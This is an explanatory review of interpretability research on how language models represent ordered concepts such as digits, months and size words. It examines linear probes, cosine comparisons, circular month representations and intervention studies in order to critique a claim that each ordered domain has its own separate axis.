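# Do ordered concepts in language models share one encoding direction? Comparing probe directions for numbers, months and size words

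## Ordered concepts, activations and linear probes

The digit "3", the month "March" and the adjective "large" have little in common except that each has a place in an order. Three comes after two, March after February, and large after medium. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn from text full of such sequences and can continue them. For example, given "If this is January, the next is", even a fairly small model answers "February". It is less clear how models represent order internally. A model might have a general-purpose representation of order, meaning one internal code or mechanism for digits, months and sizes. It might also have learned each sequence separately, without any shared code or mechanism.

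An ordered domain is a set of items with a conventional order, such as the digits or the months, and an item's rank is the number of its place in that order. March has rank 3. One way to test whether a model marks rank 3 the same way for "March" as for "3" is to fit a simple formula for each domain that estimates rank from the model's internal state, then compare the formulas' directions. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, found the directions nearly at right angles, and concluded that each domain has its own axis. How much this measurement shows depends on what "direction" means here and how the direction is found.

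### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a token's vector at any layer as its original vector plus all the updates so far.

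An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studies Llama-2 models whose activations have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so one can treat each activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The token "March" corresponds to different points at early and late layers.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If the model encodes rank this way in every ordered domain, each domain has a rank direction, and we can test whether the model encodes order the same way across domains by checking whether these directions agree.

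*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people place numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The strong version of the modern hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, and the weak version is that some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, including the circles in which some models arrange the months. The weak version is very hard to refute, because any concept without a linear direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify its model, layer, concept and data. This seems right, since "rank is linear" is too vague to test, while "rank among the digits is linear at layer 10 of this model" is specific enough.

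### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a property from an activation by weighting the activation's numbers and adding them up. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a classifier, for sorting inputs into categories. For rank, a regression is the natural form:

predicted rank = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and sum the products". Dividing w by its Euclidean length gives the probe direction.

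Suppose activations had only three numbers, and a toy model gave the first three digits these:

| Digit | Activation |
|---|---|
| "1" | (1, 3, 2) |
| "2" | (2, 0, 2) |
| "3" | (3, 3, 2) |

The first number rises with rank, the second separates odd digits from even ones, and the third is the same for every digit. The weights w = (1, 0, 0) with b = 0 recover all three ranks exactly.

Ordinary regression finds weights by minimising the squared errors, summed over the items, where item i has rank rᵢ and activation hᵢ:

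Σ (rᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)²

With thousands of dimensions and about a dozen items, infinitely many choices of w bring this sum to zero. The toy has the same trouble. Since the third number is always 2, the weights (1, 0, 5) with b = −10 are also exact, and they point somewhere else entirely. Ridge regression breaks the tie with a penalty on long weight vectors:

Σ (rᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The number λ, greater than zero, sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With the penalty, there is exactly one solution. For the toy example with λ = 1, it is w = (0.67, 0, 0), which gives predictions of 1.33, 2 and 2.67. The penalty pulls the predictions towards the middle, but the probe direction is (1, 0, 0). This direction depends partly on the method, because the weight vector (1, 0, 5) fits the three activations just as well as (1, 0, 0) and is ruled out only because the penalty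 favours shorter weight vectors.

Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) still uses this kind of probe for continuous quantities, with a fitted constant b and a value of λ chosen by testing on held-out items.

Probes need to be tested on held-out items because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a dozen ranks even if the activations contain no information about order. Leave-one-out testing fits the probe on all items but one, predicts the rank of the missing item, and repeats this for each item. Small domains leave few other options. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out that a probe for weekdays has only six examples to learn from when one of the seven days is held out.

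The leave-one-out test can fail even in the toy model, which stores rank exactly on one axis. A ridge probe with a tiny penalty, fitted only on "1" and "2", has weights near (0.1, −0.3, 0) and b = 1.8, because those two digits differ more in the odd–even coordinate than in the first coordinate. It predicts a rank of 1.2 for "3". When "1" is left out instead, its predicted rank is 2.8. Only "2" is predicted correctly. These predictions are usually scored with R², which is 1 when they are perfect, 0 when they are no better than guessing the average rank every time, and negative when they are worse than that. Here R² is −2.24. A poor leave-one-out score on a short list may therefore be due only to the list's length.

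A good score shows only that rank can be recovered from the activation. Barez and colleagues warn that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Principal components, subspaces and cosine similarity

A probe is trained to predict rank, using ranks the researcher supplies. Principal component analysis uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations spreads out most, called the first principal component, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

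The first principal component sometimes captures order, but not always. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) reports that in eight versions of ALBERT, an early compact language model, the words "first" to "seventh" fall in the right order along this component, while "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" bunch together and often swap places. In the toy example, the odd–even number accounts for three quarters of the total variance, so the first component is the odd–even axis and rank appears in the second. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of the method, which misses structure that does not lie along the directions of greatest variance.

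A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. A concept may need more than one direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear" does not have to mean "one-dimensional".

Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

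cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions (at right angles) and −1 for opposite ones. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. The two exact probes from the toy, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5), have a cosine of only 0.20, even though both give the same ranks for the three digits.

The encoding direction is the direction in which activations move as rank increases. From "1" to "3", the toy activation moves by (2, 0, 0), so the encoding direction is (1, 0, 0). The ridge probe's direction matches it here, but the two can differ. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe's weights and a movement between activations are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

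### Interventions

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing an activation along a chosen direction or subspace partway through the computation and observing the output. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

The simplest is to add a multiple of the direction. Adding (2, 0, 0) to the toy's "1" turns (1, 3, 2) into (3, 3, 2), which is exactly the activation of "3". If the model then counts on to "4" instead of "2", the first axis matters to its counting. Activation patching does something similar with borrowed material, copying the part of an activation that lies in the chosen subspace from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher can also delete a direction w altogether by replacing h with

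h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting the first axis leaves both "1" and "3" at (0, 3, 2), and no later layer could tell them apart at that point.

If the output changes after an intervention, that is evidence of causal influence. An unchanged output after a deletion is weaker evidence against such influence, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere or reach the answer another way.

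### Three pictures of two ordered domains

Now put digits and months in the same three-dimensional space. To keep the numbers small, drop the odd–even distinction and let the third number be a domain label, 2 for digits and −2 for months. The two domains could then relate in at least these ways:

| Item | Parallel lines | Orthogonal lines | Shared positions plus label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
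| "2" | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| "3" | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| "January" | (1, 0, −2) | (0, 1, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| "February" | (2, 0, −2) | (0, 2, −2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| "March" | (3, 0, −2) | (0, 3, −2) | (1, 1, −2) |

With parallel lines, both domains move along (1, 0, 0) as rank increases, so the cosine between their encoding directions is 1. The digit probe, with weights (1, 0, 0), also gives the right rank for every month. Applying a probe fitted on one domain to items from another tests transfer, which is perfect here. There is some evidence that people also encode different domains in a shared way. In *Neural structure mapping in human probabilistic reward learning*, Luyckx, Nili and colleagues (2019) recorded neural signals while volunteers looked at numbers and, later, while they learned how often unfamiliar images paid out. Images that rarely paid out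 produced patterns resembling those for small numbers, and images that often paid out produced patterns resembling those for large numbers, as if the brain had placed the new images on its existing number line.

If the lines are orthogonal, the cosine is 0, and the digit probe returns 0 for January, February and March alike. Singh's conclusion describes this arrangement. However, a single probe fitted to the pooled data, with weights (1, 1, 0), can still read all six ranks correctly even though the domains share no direction. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their own latitude probe might similarly be the sum of one direction for cities and an orthogonal one for natural landmarks. They therefore held out whole classes of entity from training and tested the probe on them. For places around the world in the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, on a scale where guessing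 scores 0.5. Such a small rise would be unlikely if the directions were wholly separate. For songs, films and books, the error rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

The last column follows *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which suggested that a model represents "February" as the sum of a vector for "second" and a vector for "month". In this scheme, every ordered domain adds its own label to a shared position code, a set of vectors that mark an item as first, second or third. Parallel lines are the special case in which the position vectors lie on a straight line. In the table they do not, since the step from first to second is (1, 0, 0) and the step from second to third is (0, 1, 0). The step from "February" to "March" is still identical to the step from "2" to "3". The domains therefore share a plane, and no single direction in it is the direction of order.

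In this case, the probes for the digits and the months are both (1, 1, 0), so their cosine is 1, as it is for parallel lines. That agreement depends on the two domains having the same number of items. Suppose a third ordered domain contains only "former" and "latter". If these words have the first two position vectors and a label of their own, a ridge probe for them points along (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the digit probe. The cosine is lower only because one list is shorter, since both domains use the same position code. Real ordered domains also differ in length. For example, there are ten digits and twelve months.

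## The test on digits, months and size words

Singh started with a simpler case, training a small Transformer, the type of network used in current language models, from scratch on one made-up ordering. The items ended up on a line. Singh then looked for similar lines in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared their directions.

### One ordering, learned from neighbours

People who hear that Ann is taller than Beth and that Beth is taller than Cara can work out that Ann is taller than Cara. Psychologists call this transitive inference. When people know an ordering well, they usually do better at comparing items that are far apart in it, and so do monkeys and rats. This pattern, the symbolic distance effect, suggests that they place the items on something like a mental number line and compare positions. If they always worked through the chain link by link, distant comparisons would be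 harder than close ones, because they involve more links.

Singh trained small Transformers on a hidden ordering, using only pairs of neighbours, and then tested them on pairs further apart. A network that only memorised the answer for each pair of neighbours would score perfectly in training but have no basis for comparing the first item with the fifth.

Singh's networks generalised to the distant pairs. As they did, the vectors for the items collapsed onto a line, and the first principal component recovered the hidden order almost perfectly. Even when every answer was right, the network was more confident about items further apart in rank, and those items were also further apart on the line. The arrangement was sensitive to the details of training, though, and Singh compares the way it appears and disappears to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its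 training data.

Other groups have found similar results. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer Transformers on neighbouring pairs from a fixed ordering of seven images. These networks were above chance at every distance in the ordering and did better at larger distances. Other networks had to read a new ordering from the examples in each input. When trained only on neighbouring pairs, they learned to look up the matching pair and copy its answer, and showed no transitive inference. Digits and months resemble the fixed ordering, since March follows February throughout a model's training text. It is therefore reasonable to look for lines in a language model.

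### The minimum-norm argument

Singh explains the line with a minimum-norm argument, meaning that training tends to settle on the solution with the smallest weights that does the job. Geerts and colleagues credit an earlier version to Lippl and colleagues (2024). A stripped-down version goes as follows. Give each item i a vector eᵢ, and let the network compare two items with a list of weights u:

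score(i, j) = u · (eⱼ − eᵢ)

A positive score means that j ranks higher. Suppose training requires a score of at least 1 whenever j comes right after i, and otherwise keeps this total as small as possible:

‖u‖² + Σ ‖eᵢ‖²

Any part of eᵢ at right angles to u adds to the total without changing any score. The solution with the smallest total has no such parts, so every item lies on one line along u. If u has length 1, the positions that give the smallest total for four items are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Neighbours are 1 apart, as training requires. The first and last items are 3 apart, so the network gets that pair right with a wide margin even though it was not trained on it. This gives both transitive inference and the symbolic distance effect.

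A real network can also memorise. Suppose it can add a separate stored number to the score of each trained pair, and these numbers count towards the total in the same way. With u kept at length 1 and four items, the total is 5 for the line alone and 3 for memorising alone, but a mixture of the two has a lower total of 1.86. In that mixture, the items sit at about −0.57, −0.14, 0.14 and 0.57, so they are still in order but no longer evenly spaced. Stored numbers make up the rest of each trained score. The network still orders the unseen pairs correctly, with scores of 0.71 for items two places apart and 1.14 for items three places apart.

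The argument concerns a single list. If a network uses the same weights u to compare items in two lists, the most efficient solution puts both along u, so they share an axis. If it uses separate weights for each list, the argument doesn't predict how the two axes are related. Singh's explanation for the lines therefore gives no reason to expect separate axes in a language model. If anything, it suggests that digits and size words would align in a model that used the same weights to answer "which is larger?" for both. The argument applies only loosely to language models, however, because they learn mostly by predicting text, not by comparing pairs.

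### Probing Qwen2.5-1.5B

Singh tested the language model on digits, months and size adjectives, three ordered domains with about ten items each. The model received each item without a surrounding sentence. When a word was split into several tokens, Singh averaged their activations. At each layer, Singh examined the principal components of each domain, fitted a linear probe for rank, scored it with leave-one-out testing, and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of probe directions.

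Feeding in single words keeps the test simple, but it may miss order that a model works out only when a question needs it. The input "March" doesn't require the model to work out the month's place in the year, and the word could equally be a verb. Averaging the activations of a word's tokens adds a smaller problem. These models process text from left to right, so if "gigantic" were split into two tokens, the activation for the first would contain no information about the second. The average would then mix a vector for the whole word with a vector for an unfinished one.

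The results were cleaner for some domains than for others. For digits, the rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was about 0.81 on the second principal component, not the first, and "0" sat well apart from the other digits. For months, the correlation was only about 0.41, and Singh describes their arrangement as cyclic, with December leading back to January. Singh describes both digits and sizes as linear, but calls digits the cleanest case in the body of the paper and puts sizes first in the summary.

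The outlying "0" could account for much of the digit result. If "1" to "9" lay on a perfect line, one step apart, and "0" were level with the start of that line but 20 steps off to the side, the first principal component would mostly separate "0" from the other digits. The second component would put those nine digits in perfect order but place "0" between "5" and "6". The rank correlation for all ten digits would then be 0.82, almost the same as Singh's 0.81 on the second component. Other arrangements could produce the same correlation.

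The probes also did poorly on the digits, with a negative leave-one-out R² in the middle layers. As in the toy model, a short list alone can cause a negative score, so this does not show that the order was absent. But the score does not support the digit probe direction in those layers.

At every layer, the cosines between the probe directions were below 0.2 in absolute value, so the directions were more than 78 degrees apart. The cosines rose slightly towards the last layers.

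The three domains give three pairs. Two of them involve months, which Singh describes as a circle, while the probe looks for a straight line. Singh calls both digits and sizes linear, but in the middle layers the digit probe has a negative score. So in those layers, we don't have good reason to trust both directions in any of the three pairs. The outer layers offer a better test, but only for digits and sizes.

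### Missing checks

Singh does not report how large a penalty the probes placed on long weight vectors. The penalty's size matters because Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations have 1,536 entries and each probe has only about ten items to fit. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, had the same problem with 26 numbers and 4,096 entries. The ridge probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but Cacioli notes that its direction was not uniquely determined. As a check, Cacioli required the first principal component of the numbers to have a correlation above 0.8 with the logarithm of their size. Singh's digits are ordered along the second component, so they might well fail a similar check.

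Singh also does not report a chance level, the spread of cosines expected if two domains had nothing in common. Even a cosine of about 0.2 can be well above chance. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.26 between the probe directions for six moral concepts at one layer of OLMo-2 1B, a model of similar size. The study treats this as evidence of a shared component because it was about 20 times the average for six matched non-moral concepts. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a cosine of 0.15 between digits and sizes, for example, would be noise or a weak but real overlap.

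It would also help to know how well two probes for the same domain agree. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted probes on two halves of the same data and compared their directions. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.52 when the probe used the last token's activation and 0.18 when it used an average over tokens. If agreement can be that low for one concept, a low cosine between two domains may reflect unreliable probes more than how the model encodes those domains. Singh could not easily have split the data this way, because half of a ten-item list is only five items. But leave-one-out testing already produces about ten probes per domain, and comparing their directions would give a rough idea of their stability. They would look more stable than they are, because any two of them share most of their items.

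Finally, the test included no interventions, so we do not know whether the model uses any of these directions. Cacioli shifted activations along a probe direction for number size and measured how far the model's comparisons moved. The effect was about four times that of random directions in an early layer of Llama-3-8B, but 1.2 times in the later layer where the numbers were most neatly arranged. Low cosines "at every layer" may therefore include layers where the model uses neither direction, and those cosines would tell us little about how it processes order.

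These gaps matter more because the result comes from only one small model and three hand-picked domains. The conclusion may be right, but there is little evidence for it.

### Work since June 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the cosine comparison. The closest later study, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), fitted probes for bracket nesting depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but did not compare probe directions across tasks.

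Some of Bassi and Tomar's results make Singh's digit probes look less odd. Number size was the messiest of their four tasks. Its averages showed no clear order and needed four or five principal components to capture 90% of the variance. In Gemma-2-9B, the number probe scored an R² of 0.55 at the first layer and fell below zero at deeper ones, which they attribute to overfitting. They had 4,000 training examples, so a longer list of items does not automatically prevent overfitting.

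Bassi and Tomar also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of separate features, to look for features shared between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, four features ranked among the top 20 for more than one task, but all four responded mainly to a value of zero, such as an unindented line of code. They call these "beginning of structure" features, not general detectors of position. Bracket depth zero also had its own direction, while depths two to ten were nearly identical. Singh's stray "0" may be a similar case, or may reflect the many other uses of the character "0".

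Singh's paper lacks interventions that other studies have run on different orderings. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small Transformer to predict line breaks, and a one-dimensional arrangement of character counts formed during training. Deleting that arrangement had no effect early in training but increasingly damaged the predictions later.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, cite Singh and find the same distance effect in small Transformers trained on seven items. They then ran a similar test on a full-sized language model, erasing the rank direction at every layer of Qwen3-32B and asking it to compare US states by population. Its direct answers became less accurate, so the model seems to use a rank direction for this ordering. Its accuracy held up when it could reason step by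 step over comparisons given in the prompt. That ability depended instead on a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

This experiment tested one ordering at a time. One could test Singh's conclusion the same way by erasing the digit direction and checking whether the model can still order the months. If its answers about digits got worse but its answers about months did not, that would be much better evidence for separate axes than a low cosine.

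### From low cosines to no general representation of order

Singh concludes that each domain has its own axis. The low cosines establish the stronger claim that the model has no general-purpose representation of order only if five premises all hold. If any of them fails, the claim could still be true for other reasons.

1. **Each domain lies on a line.** As rank increases, the activations must keep moving in the same direction. Otherwise the domain has no single encoding direction to compare. Singh's description of the months as cyclic already counts against this for one of the three domains.

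2. **The probe finds that line.** The probe direction must match the encoding direction, and a list of about ten items does not guarantee that it will.

3. **A cosine below 0.2 means the directions are unrelated.** This depends on the chance level. It also depends on how high the cosine would be if two domains did share a direction and the probes measured it imperfectly.

4. **Without a shared direction, nothing about order is shared.** Two domains could have different overall directions and still have something in common, such as the position code that Gould and colleagues proposed.

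5. **The model therefore has no general-purpose representation of order.** Even if the activations for digits and months had nothing in common, the model might process them with the same mechanism. The attention heads that Russin and colleagues identified are one candidate, since the reasoning that relied on them did not need the rank direction.

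## Whether each ordered set lies on a straight line

The first premise, that each domain lies on a line, fails if the items lie on a curve, where the direction changes from one rank to the next. A linear probe still returns a single direction, but that direction is a compromise between the steps and can depend on choices unrelated to the model. The months are the clearest example.

### Twelve months on a circle

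Suppose a model placed the months evenly around a circle of radius 1. January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with 30 degrees between neighbours. Regressing month number on the two coordinates x and y gives

predicted rank = 6.5 − 1.00x − 3.73y

and these predictions:

| Month | Rank | Predicted | Month | Rank | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 5.5 | July | 7 | 7.5 |
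| February | 2 | 3.8 | August | 8 | 9.2 |
| March | 3 | 2.8 | September | 9 | 10.2 |
| April | 4 | 2.8 | October | 10 | 10.2 |
| May | 5 | 3.8 | November | 11 | 9.2 |
| June | 6 | 5.5 | December | 12 | 7.5 |

The predictions have a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranks, and R² is 0.63. Leave-one-out testing lowers R² to 0.34, still well above zero. But the probe predicts the same rank for January and June, and the lowest ranks for March and April. Its direction runs across the circle from the gap between March and April to the gap between September and October. No linear probe can fit the ranks better in this plane. A single principal component can have a correlation anywhere from 0 to 0.79, depending on its direction, so the 0.41 that Singh found for months is within the range for a perfect circle.

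The probe direction also depends on where we start counting. A company whose financial year begins in April might number April 1 and March 12. If we fit a probe to the same twelve activations with these new ranks, its direction turns by 90 degrees. In general, each one-month shift of the starting point turns the direction by 30 degrees:

| First month | January | February | March | April | May | June | July |
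|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the January-first probe | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

The January-first (calendar year) and April-first (financial year) probes are orthogonal, although they were fitted to the same circle in the same model. A cosine of zero between two probes is therefore not enough to show that the model has separate representations.

Real activations have many more than two dimensions, so a probe's direction can lie mostly outside the plane of the circle. Suppose each month also has a component in its own direction, at right angles to the circle and to every other month's separate direction. If this component is half as long as the circle's radius, a ridge probe with a tiny penalty can fit all twelve ranks exactly. It does this mostly by using the separate directions to correct the errors in the table above, which puts its direction 76 degrees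 away from the plane of the circle.

Suppose the digits lie on a line inside the months' plane. The cosine between the digits' encoding direction and this months probe then cannot exceed 0.25. If the digit line is equally likely to point any way within the plane, the absolute value of the cosine is below 0.2 about 61% of the time, compared with 13% without the separate directions. A low cosine between digits and months is therefore some evidence against a shared plane if the probe lies close to the months' plane, but very little if it doesn't.

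### Circles in language models

It is easy to find a circle by accident, for the same reason that a probe can fit a dozen ranks exactly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) therefore began *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* with a search that did not use labels. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and looked at the principal components of each group. In GPT-2 small, three of the groups contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The years show that a domain can curve without being cyclic, since 1999 does not lead back to 1900.

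To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of the 144 month questions and 29 of the 49 weekday questions, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

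Engels and colleagues then intervened on the token for the day or month. They fitted a circular probe, which maps an activation to a point on a circle instead of a line, using only the first five principal components to limit overfitting. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the new day or month almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, especially for days.

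This is good evidence that the models use the circle. The intervention worked even though it set the rest of the activation to its average, which would have erased any separate January-to-December line at that token. Engels and colleagues also tested Mistral on weekdays by moving the activation to points across the plane, inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the angle encodes the day.

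One could fairly object that the April-first probe is artificial, because January really is the first month and Llama-3.1-8B seems to number the months from January at some stage. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model what month comes a given number of months after another. It was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December. For "six months after August", their interventions indicate that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, treating August as 8, and then converts 14 to February.

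However, this numbering appears at the last token of the question, where the model computes the answer. At the month's own token, Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of circle that Engels and colleagues did. Singh's test used activations from the month names themselves, so the circle is the relevant shape. Counting from January is a sensible way to label those activations, but they still lie on a circle.

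Researchers have more recently disagreed about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday, as if the points between two days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. These were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between one weekday and the next.

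They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, but admit that the pattern of sensitivity is not conclusive because researchers don't yet know what causes it. Whether the weekdays are seven points or a continuous ring, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so there is no single encoding direction.

### Digits and larger numbers

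Numbers are perhaps the most likely of the three sets to lie on a straight line, because they do not wrap around. Their written digits do, however, as when 9 is followed by 10. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) noticed that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to arithmetic problems often had only one wrong digit. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

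Levy and Geva fitted a separate circular probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000. These probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, though it was about 70% in base 5. A single circular probe for the whole value recovered the number less than 1% of the time. They also tried linear probes, which were less accurate than the circular ones.

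Levy and Geva then moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325 if the digit is the 7. Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A linear intervention aimed at a particular number worked less than 1% of the time. So the circles have some effect on the output, but exact hits are rare enough that the model may well represent the same number in other ways too, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

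If the digits 0 to 9 were evenly spaced on a circle, the best linear readout would have a correlation of 0.80 with their value, so Singh's 0.81 for digits does not favor a line over a circle. Comparing the steps between consecutive digits is a more direct test. The step from "2" to "3" points the same way as the step from "7" to "8" if the digits lie on a straight line, but the opposite way if they lie on a circle.

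A line and a circle can also coexist. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* describes number codes as sinusoidal, meaning that they consist of waves with different periods. A wave of period T gives the number n two coordinates:

(cos(360° × n/T), sin(360° × n/T))

As n increases, this point goes around a circle once every T numbers. The numbers 3 and 13 land on the same point when T = 10, but 36 degrees apart when T = 100. Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from Llama-3.1-8B when it did addition. A code with this many periods needs several dimensions, which fits Bassi and Tomar's results for number size.

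The digits 0 to 9 go almost all the way around the circle with period 10. On the circle with period 100, they cover only 32 degrees, and such a short arc is almost straight. Digits could therefore have an approximate encoding direction as well as the period-10 circle. This is the best reason to keep digits in a comparison of directions, but it holds only if the probe picks up the short arc instead of the period-10 circle.

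*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also applied its sinusoidal probe to other ordered domains in six models. In leave-one-out tests, the best probes identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months in every model, and between 5 and 8 of the number words from "one" to "ten". The day or month they missed was always the first in the list. When the researchers reversed the list, the probes missed the new first item, Sunday or December, so the researchers suspect a flaw in the probe.

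These scores are impressive for such short lists, though they are the best found for each model and may be slightly inflated. They do not prove that the items form a circle, because the probe learns the period of each wave. A wave with a period much longer than the list is nearly straight over that range, so the probe could also score well on items that lie on a line.

### Shapes that depend on the question

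Tiblias and colleagues found that a domain's shape can change with the question, whereas each domain discussed so far had a fixed shape or mixture of shapes. They proposed a shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters, and calculated how far apart the items would be on it. They then fitted a linear projection of the activations to reproduce these distances and tested it on held-out items. They used dates instead of months, which gave them hundreds of possible items.

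The prompts described three people who each did something on a different date. When a question about who did it first followed the description, the activations at the prompt's last token formed a circle. When the question was about seasons, such as who was born in spring, Llama-3.2-3B's activations formed clusters. For durations, the best fit was a line with logarithmic spacing.

Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions that Tiblias and colleagues' method identified made the model less accurate, while adding it to a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The choice of shape is less certain than the importance of these dimensions, because several shapes often scored almost equally well and the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. They suggest that a model may represent the same items in several arrangements and use whichever suits the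 task.

Singh's single-word inputs could well produce activations with different shapes from those for "Which comes first, March or May?", at least at the token where the model has to answer. It would be fairer to ask the same question in every domain, such as "Which comes first?", and compare the activations at that token.

### Comparing lines and planes

A single cosine is meaningful only if both domains lie roughly on lines. Of Singh's three pairs, only the pair of digits and size words might meet this condition, and none of the other studies in this section tested size words. For the other two pairs, we need a measure that compares whole planes.

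Principal angles do this. To find the first one between two subspaces A and B, take the direction in A and the direction in B that are closest to each other:

cos θ₁ = the largest value of u · v, for u in A and v in B, both of length 1

The second principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in A perpendicular to u and a direction in B perpendicular to v. Two planes have two principal angles, and a line and a plane have one. Two lines also have one, which is the angle given by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues call two subspaces nearly orthogonal if the largest cosine between any direction in one and any direction in the other stays within a set limit, which means the first principal angle must be large.

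The January-first and April-first calendars lie in the same plane, so both principal angles are 0 even though the cosine between their probes is 0. If the months lie in the plane of the first two coordinates and the weekdays in the plane of the first and third, the planes overlap in only one direction, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The cosine between the month and weekday probes could then be anything from −1 to 1, depending on where each cycle starts and how it is rotated within its plane.

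| Pair | Shapes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and size words | Two lines, if the digits are straight enough | One cosine |
| Size words and months | A line and a circle | The angle between a direction and a plane |
| Weekdays and months | Two circles | Both principal angles between two planes |
| Months and three-digit numbers | One circle and several circles | Principal angles between the months' plane and each number plane |

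Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction for clock time was 88 degrees from the weekday plane. This would normally be a much stronger result than a low cosine between two directions, because it means the clock-time direction is nearly perpendicular to every direction in the plane. But some of this result comes from the method, because clock time dominated the first principal component, the weekday plane consisted of the second and third, and principal components are always at right angles to each other.

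Their intervention is better evidence. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it just as far along a direction for "early" and "late" outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

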